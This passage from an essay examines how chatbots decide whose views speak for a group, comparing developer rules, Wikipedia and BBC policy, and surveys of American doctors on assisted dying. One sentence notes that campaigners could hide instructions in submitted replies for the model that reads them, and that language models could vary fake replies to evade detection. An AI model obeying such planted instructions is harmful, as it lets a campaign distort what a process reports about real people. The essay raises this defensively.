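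An organised campaign can also create a fake bloc. Suppose someone adds 26 fake replies, all approving the same statement, to the 100 genuine ones. With 126 apparent members and five places, the threshold for a guaranteed place rises to 25.2. The fake bloc is now entitled to a place, and the 25 real opponents of contraception lose their guarantee. A rule designed to protect minorities is especially vulnerable to this because a campaign needs only a fifth of the replies to secure a place.

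Software can catch identical form letters, but a campaigner can use a language model to word each one differently. A campaigner could also hide instructions in a reply for the model that reads it, and Fish and colleagues say that their process needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions. They suggest letting participants vote on both the finished statements and the ones participants wrote themselves, and rejecting the selection if it leaves out a large enough bloc. This would expose many of the model's mistakes, but the fake members could vote too.

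Checking that each reply comes from a real Catholic would keep out invented people, but it wouldn't stop an organiser from persuading 26 parishioners to write in. There would be nothing dishonest about that. Their replies would be good evidence that some Catholics hold the view and of why they do, but not of how many others hold it.

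## Rules for choosing voices, and an answer built by them

A company that offers a chatbot can decide what its model should do when parishioners' letters to a diocese, the Church's documents and the polls disagree, even though it can't find out who persuaded the 26 parishioners to write. Several companies have published rules for how their models should behave.

### What the developers' rules cover

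The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, tells them to describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it (OpenAI, 2025). It also asks them to explain the cultural context of less mainstream traditions and to represent such groups respectfully.

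This works reasonably well for "Should euthanasia be legal?", which is one of OpenAI's own examples. It is harder to apply to "What do doctors think about euthanasia?" Acceptance could mean acceptance among doctors, the public or people who write reliable sources. The user also needs evidence about what doctors think, not evidence for and against euthanasia.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy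 and practice, so the older rule on significant views is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

Two of the changes matter for group views. According to Mowshowitz, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. For the question about doctors, it would give both the medical associations' positions and the surveys. Newsroom America reports that the model should also use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what the user wants. This could help a nursing student who has spent a week asking about codes of ethics, because that history is a good reason to choose one sense of the question. But a model that remembers a user's campaign for assisted dying might open with the polls because that user will like them, and with the associations for an opponent. The model should not use a user's history to choose the more welcome answer.

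Other companies that build chatbots on OpenAI's models can change some of the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A Catholic publisher could therefore run a chatbot that answers every question about Catholics from the catechism, and its users might never see the instruction. OpenAI has promised not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but it acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

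Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution and describes as the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying Claude should be "unbiased and even-handed" and lean towards balanced information on political questions. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic also instructed Claude to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that people who hold it would accept the statement as their own. This helps guard against misportrayal, but a model can pass the test without information about how many people hold the view.

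Anthropic also measures even-handedness by giving a model pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposite political sides. A second model judges whether the two answers are equally good. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune. Newer models have since replaced all four. The scores also depend on the judge. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked pairs down when one answer had better evidence or a clearer structure, and seemed to give these differences more weight than the other judge, an OpenAI model, did. A model could get full marks from either judge while exaggerating Republican and Democratic opinions equally.

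Google has set a similar default for its Gemini app, which should offer several perspectives on a subjective topic unless the user asks for only one.

These rules call for balance between views on an issue, but none of them specifies whose words count as a group's. A model can balance the arguments about assisted dying and still be wrong about what doctors think.

### How Wikipedia and the BBC decide

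Wikipedia's volunteer editors have dealt with a version of this problem for more than twenty years. Their neutrality policy requires an article to represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. Editors call this due weight, and they must ignore how common a view is among the general public. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, suggested a test in 2003. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent adherents who are easy to name.

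The rule keeps a popular mistake from displacing an expert finding, as an encyclopedia article on vaccines should. For a group's beliefs, the result depends on how an editor applies the rule. An editor could count published arguments about contraception by Catholics, which would give most of the space to bishops and theologians. Wales's test has the same bias, because a view must have prominent adherents to pass, and the view of Catholics who quietly use the pill has few. But the editor could instead treat "most American Catholics accept contraception" as a factual claim and look for the most reliable source on it, which is a survey. The second approach follows the policy equally well and gives a far better account of what Catholics believe.

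The BBC's editorial guidelines require "due impartiality". "Due" means adequate and appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and what the audience expects, so opposing sides needn't get equal time, and an editor judges how much each deserves. Under the guidelines, programme makers also shouldn't assume that academics, charities and think tanks are neutral, and should tell the audience about a contributor's relevant affiliations.

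Anyone can check an article against Wikipedia's rule by reading its sources, but an article that follows the rule will repeat those sources' choice of voices. A BBC editor who notices that the press keeps quoting the same two campaigners can call somebody else. But outsiders can't easily check that editor's judgment, and no editor reviews a chatbot's answers one by one. The BBC's rule on affiliations is easier to apply to a chatbot, because a model can state a speaker's role in a few words.

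### Five policies compared

A developer who wanted a single rule for choosing voices could consider at least five.

| Policy | What it gets right | Whom it leaves out | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the recognised authority | Doctrine, policy and decisions | Members who disagree, and groups with no authority | Win control of the body, or found another with a similar name |
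| Report the survey majority | What most members think | The minority, and groups too small to survey | Commission a poll with a favourable question |
| Weight views by reliable sources | Disputes among scholars and officials | Members whom nobody interviews | Publish more and get quoted more |
| Quote a spread of members | Members' reasons and how much they vary | Members who never wrote anything | Organise a letter-writing campaign |
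| Ask the user which sense they mean | What the user wants to know | The voices the user doesn't choose | Pick whichever voice suits one's argument |

The first policy depends on recognising the right authority. In 2002 some American paediatricians who objected to the American Academy of Pediatrics' support for adoption by gay couples founded the American College of Pediatricians. The College has hundreds of members, while the Academy has more than 60,000. Their names don't show which is larger, and a model that quotes the College as the voice of paediatricians has followed the policy based on the information it has.

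A more general objection is that official statements hide dissent. A body that passes a resolution by 51% publishes one text, and people who read only that text may think everyone agreed. Many bodies publish their votes and minority reports, which a model can include, but others deliberate in private. The public learned how Pope Paul VI's birth control commission had split only because someone leaked its report in 1967. A better reply to the objection is that the word "official" already limits the claim, and a survey can show how many members reject the position.

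Critics of the second policy object that it reduces a tradition to a headcount. Catholicism includes centuries of argument, and a Catholic may accept that the Church's teaching on contraception is authoritative while failing to follow it. A poll that asks only whether the Church should allow contraception won't record that distinction. In 1908 the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who later became a Catholic, called tradition "the democracy of the dead" because it gives a vote to our ancestors, whom polls can't include.

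This is a good reason not to use polls to answer questions about doctrine, but a weak one for leaving them out of answers about what Catholics think, because those answers are about the living Catholics whom polls sample. Leaving out the poll doesn't give us the ancestors' views directly either. Somebody alive today, usually an official or a scholar, has to say what the tradition requires, and other Catholics may dispute their account. Pollsters can also ask better questions, such as whether a person accepts the Church's authority on the subject as well as whether they agree with its teaching.

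The objection to headcounts is strongest where some members know more than others. A survey on assisted dying counts a dermatologist's opinion the same as that of a doctor who cares for dying patients every day. That may suit someone who wants to know what doctors think, but someone looking for expert guidance would prefer the second doctor's opinion. A model can give the results for palliative care specialists separately if a pollster has published them.

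Quoting a range of members conveys reasons better than any of the other policies. If members have written down their views, a rule such as justified representation can also guarantee that a large enough bloc is represented. But most members of most groups haven't written anything, and a reader can't tell from five quotations whether the second speaker speaks for 10% of the group or 40%.

Asking users whose view they want seems the most respectful policy, and for a long research task it is probably worth the delay. For an ordinary question it often fails, because many people don't know that the Church's teaching and Catholics' opinions differ. Asking which they want already reveals the difference, so the chatbot might as well give both. A campaigner who wants to claim that doctors oppose assisted dying can also exploit the choice by picking the official position and taking a screenshot that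 leaves out the question.

### A procedure that combines them

The policies fail on different questions, so a developer can use some to make up for the faults of others. The steps below combine evidence about groups, spokespeople, surveys and models. No developer has published them as a rule, and nobody has tested them together.

1. Settle whether the question is about people or an institution. If the wording and context leave this open, answer both, starting with the more natural reading.
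2. Settle what type of group it is and who belongs to it. Find out whether it has an office that can decide for it, a body that votes, or neither. If different definitions of membership would change the answer, choose one and name it.
3. Look for an authorised position. Find the body's own text, the date, whom the text binds and the result of any vote.
4. Look for a sound survey of members on the same question. Note the date, the wording, the number of people and how the pollster found them.
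5. Label every voice by its role and its mandate, meaning who chose the speaker and for what. A person who would fail Salkin's test for a spokesperson can still appear, but only as an individual.
6. State the split. Give the shares if a survey supports them, and mention any large minority.
7. Say what is unknown, including any part of the question that the evidence doesn't cover.

The first two steps precede the search because they determine what the model searches for. If the model searches before defining who belongs to the community, it will adopt the top result's definition.

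Some steps will turn up nothing. Atheists, for example, have no authorised position, and a model should say this rather than present the best-known atheist author's view as one. If there is no survey, the model could estimate what share of the group holds each view, but its estimates are too unreliable to present as findings. It should call them estimates or write only that people in the group disagree.

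The procedure makes answers longer, and a user who wants one sentence may stop reading before the second voice appears. It also needs several searches where a simpler rule would need one. It can still be manipulated, since an organisation can exaggerate its mandate on its website and a model may copy the description. A developer could test the procedure by having models answer the same questions with and without it, then asking readers what they believe about each group.

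### What American doctors think about assisted dying

Assisted dying here means that a doctor prescribes a lethal drug for a terminally ill patient to take. Euthanasia, in which the doctor administers the drug, is illegal in every American state. The question "What do American doctors think about assisted dying?" refers to people, so member opinion is the natural place to start. But "think" covers at least three questions: whether the practice is ethical, whether it should be legal, and whether a doctor would personally take part.

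People also disagree about what to call the practice. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses "physician-assisted suicide", while campaigners for legalisation prefer "medical aid in dying". White, an AMA delegate from Louisiana who opposes the practice, quotes the American College of Physicians' complaint that the softer terms "lump categories of action together". Supporters reply that a dying patient who wants to avoid a painful death isn't suicidal in the ordinary sense. The choice of term can change a poll's result. When Gallup asked Americans in 2013 whether doctors should be able to end a dying patient's life by painless means, 70% said yes, compared with 51% when it asked about helping the patient "commit suicide". A model can follow the user's wording and keep each organisation's term inside quotation marks.

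No single office can decide for the medical profession, but several doctors' organisations vote on policy. The best known is the American Medical Association (AMA), whose Code of Medical Ethics has since 1994 called physician-assisted suicide "fundamentally incompatible with the physician's role as healer", as quoted in Evangelization Station's *American Medical Association Reaffirms Opposition to Assisted Suicide*. A separate AMA policy "strongly opposes any bill to legalize" the practice. BioEdge's *American Medical Association spurns assisted suicide proposals* describes a meeting at which delegates refused to delete that policy or adopt neutrality. The Code covers whether assisted suicide is ethical, while the policy on bills covers whether it should be legal and is the better match for most surveys.

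In June 2025 the AMA's delegates reaffirmed the association's opposition to assisted dying and kept the term "physician assisted suicide", according to National Catholic Register's *AMA Stands Firm Against Doctor-Assisted Suicide as Lawmakers Push Forward*. The delegates were less settled in 2018, when a council recommended keeping the existing guidance but they voted 56% to 44% to have the council study it further, according to Anchorage Daily News' *American Medical Association to keep reviewing its opposition to assisted death* (2018). American Medical Association's *Physicians to continue examination of physician-assisted suicide* described a "thoughtful, morally admirable range of views" among them. A delegate could want more study and still oppose assisted dying, so the 56% didn't necessarily want to change the guidance. A year later the delegates voted overwhelmingly to keep the Code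 as it was, according to Evangelization Station.

Active members also influence the official position. The Catholic Medical Association, which opposes assisted dying, reports that many of its members who also belong to the AMA testified in person before the 2025 vote. More of them commented online, where supporters of the AMA's existing position greatly outnumbered opponents. This is proper, and the other side could do the same. But the comments reflect the views of activists, and a model could easily treat them as a poll of doctors.

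The National Catholic Register quotes Tim Millea, a retired orthopaedic surgeon, and identifies him as both a senior AMA member and chair of the Catholic Medical Association's committee on healthcare policy. A chatbot that shortened this to "Tim Millea, a senior AMA member" would leave out his Catholic Medical Association role, which best explains his opinion.

### How many doctors the AMA speaks for

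Estimates of the share of American doctors who belong to the AMA usually fall between about 15 and 25%, varying partly because some counts include students and retired doctors. American Medical Association (2026) lists 784 AMA members among 3,672 eligible hip and knee surgeons in one society (21%), 389 of 1,961 in an epilepsy society (20%) and 101 of 230 in a neuroimaging society (43%). These shares aren't typical, because a small society generally needs at least 20% AMA membership to qualify for seats in the AMA's House of Delegates.

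The AMA can fairly reply that its House represents more doctors than pay its dues. Zeale, a news site, reports that the House has more than 600 voting delegates, who represent state medical associations, specialist societies and other professional groups. Still, the delegates who voted on assisted dying may never have asked doctors who belong only to a state society for their views.

The other societies don't all agree with the AMA. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also opposes legalisation. Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for legal assisted dying, lists the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine and the American Academy of Neurology as supporters in *Prominent National Medical Associations Support Medical Aid in Dying*. All three differ from the AMA, but they are neutral rather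 than supportive. The family physicians and the palliative care specialists have adopted forms of neutrality, and the neurologists dropped their opposition in 2018 and left the matter to each member's conscience.

The same leaflet lists 13 state medical societies and the District of Columbia's under a heading about patients directing their own care, which isn't a position on the law. Several of these societies, including California's and Massachusetts', moved from opposition to neutrality. Another leaflet, Compassion & Choices' *Physicians Support for Medical Aid in Dying Is Growing* (2024), has a different list of national supporters, including the American Medical Women's Association and an association of student nurses, who aren't doctors.

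### What the surveys of doctors found

Compassion & Choices' *Physician Attitudes Toward Medical Aid in Dying* (2024) collects the results of three national surveys.

| Survey | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medscape, 2020 | Should it be legal for terminally ill patients? | 55% | 28% |
| Yale School of Medicine, 2019 | Should it be legal in your state? | 60% | 37% |
| Society of Gynecologic Oncology, undated | Would you provide it to your patients? | 61–63% | 32–33% |

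In a poll by Medscape, a medical news website, 5,000 doctors answered, with 55% saying yes, 28% no and 17% "it depends", according to Compassion & Choices' *First Physician Poll Since COVID-19 Shows Doctors Support Medical Aid in Dying* (2020). The headline's "2-1 margin" leaves out the 17%. If all of them had answered no, support would still have led by 55% to 45%.

The Medscape result is less precise than its large number of responses suggests, because the respondents were website users who chose to answer. The Yale survey's question about legality was much the same, and a majority there was also in favour, which makes it less likely that Medscape's majority is due only to who responded.

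The exact wording of Medscape's question is uncertain too, because Compassion & Choices gives three versions. One leaflet asks whether "physician-assisted suicide or physician-assisted dying" should be "made legal". Another uses both terms but asks whether it should be "allowed", and the press release leaves out the word "suicide". The results are probably genuine, but a model should look for Medscape's own questionnaire before quoting the question.

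The third survey measured willingness to take part in assisted dying, but only among specialists in gynaecological cancers, who treat many dying patients. Their answers can't represent those of paediatricians or surgeons. So the evidence is fairly good on whether doctors want assisted dying to be legal, but much weaker on how many would provide it.

A search would also return surveys that look relevant but aren't. The BMJ Group describes an international survey of doctors' wishes for their own end-of-life care, not their views on what the law should be. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 34% of Americans consider assisted dying morally acceptable, 29% say it isn't a moral issue and 35% call it wrong, but those figures describe the public rather than doctors. A model that found no survey of doctors might use them anyway, because they are newer and come from a better sample than anything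 available on doctors.

### A poor answer and a better one

A chatbot could read most of these sources and still write this:

> Doctors oppose physician-assisted suicide, which they consider fundamentally incompatible with their role as healers. But some support medical aid in dying, and the issue remains controversial within the medical community.

Almost every phrase in the answer comes from a real source. But the first sentence presents the AMA's official position as the opinion of doctors, though most doctors aren't AMA members. The second calls a majority in two national surveys "some doctors". The answer also uses the opponents' term in one sentence and the supporters' term in the next, so an inattentive reader might think they refer to two different practices. Because it mentions both sides politely, a judge looking only for balance might well approve of it.

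A chatbot that relied on Compassion & Choices could just as easily make the opposite mistake and write that doctors back medical aid in dying by two to one and that leading medical associations agree.

The procedure would lead to something more like this:

> Surveys suggest that most American doctors want assisted dying to be legal for terminally ill patients. In a 2020 Medscape survey of 5,000 doctors, 55% supported this, 28% opposed it and 17% said it depends. A 2019 Yale survey found 60% in favour and 37% against. These surveys are several years old, and Medscape's wasn't a random sample, so the figures are approximate. The American Medical Association officially opposes the practice, which it calls "physician-assisted suicide", and its delegates reaffirmed this in June 2025, but most doctors don't belong to the association. The American College of Physicians is also opposed, while several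 state and specialist societies are neutral. Doctors who want the practice to be legal may not be willing to take part in it, and there is little good evidence on how many would prescribe the drugs themselves.

The answer opens with the surveys because the user asked about doctors. If the user had asked for the medical profession's position, the second paragraph should come first. A patient who wants to know whether her own doctor would help her would learn more from her state's law and a conversation with the doctor than from either paragraph.

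The better answer is about four times as long as the poor one. On a phone or smart speaker, where a model may have room for only one sentence, it could say that most doctors in surveys from 2019 and 2020 wanted assisted dying to be legal, although the American Medical Association opposes it.
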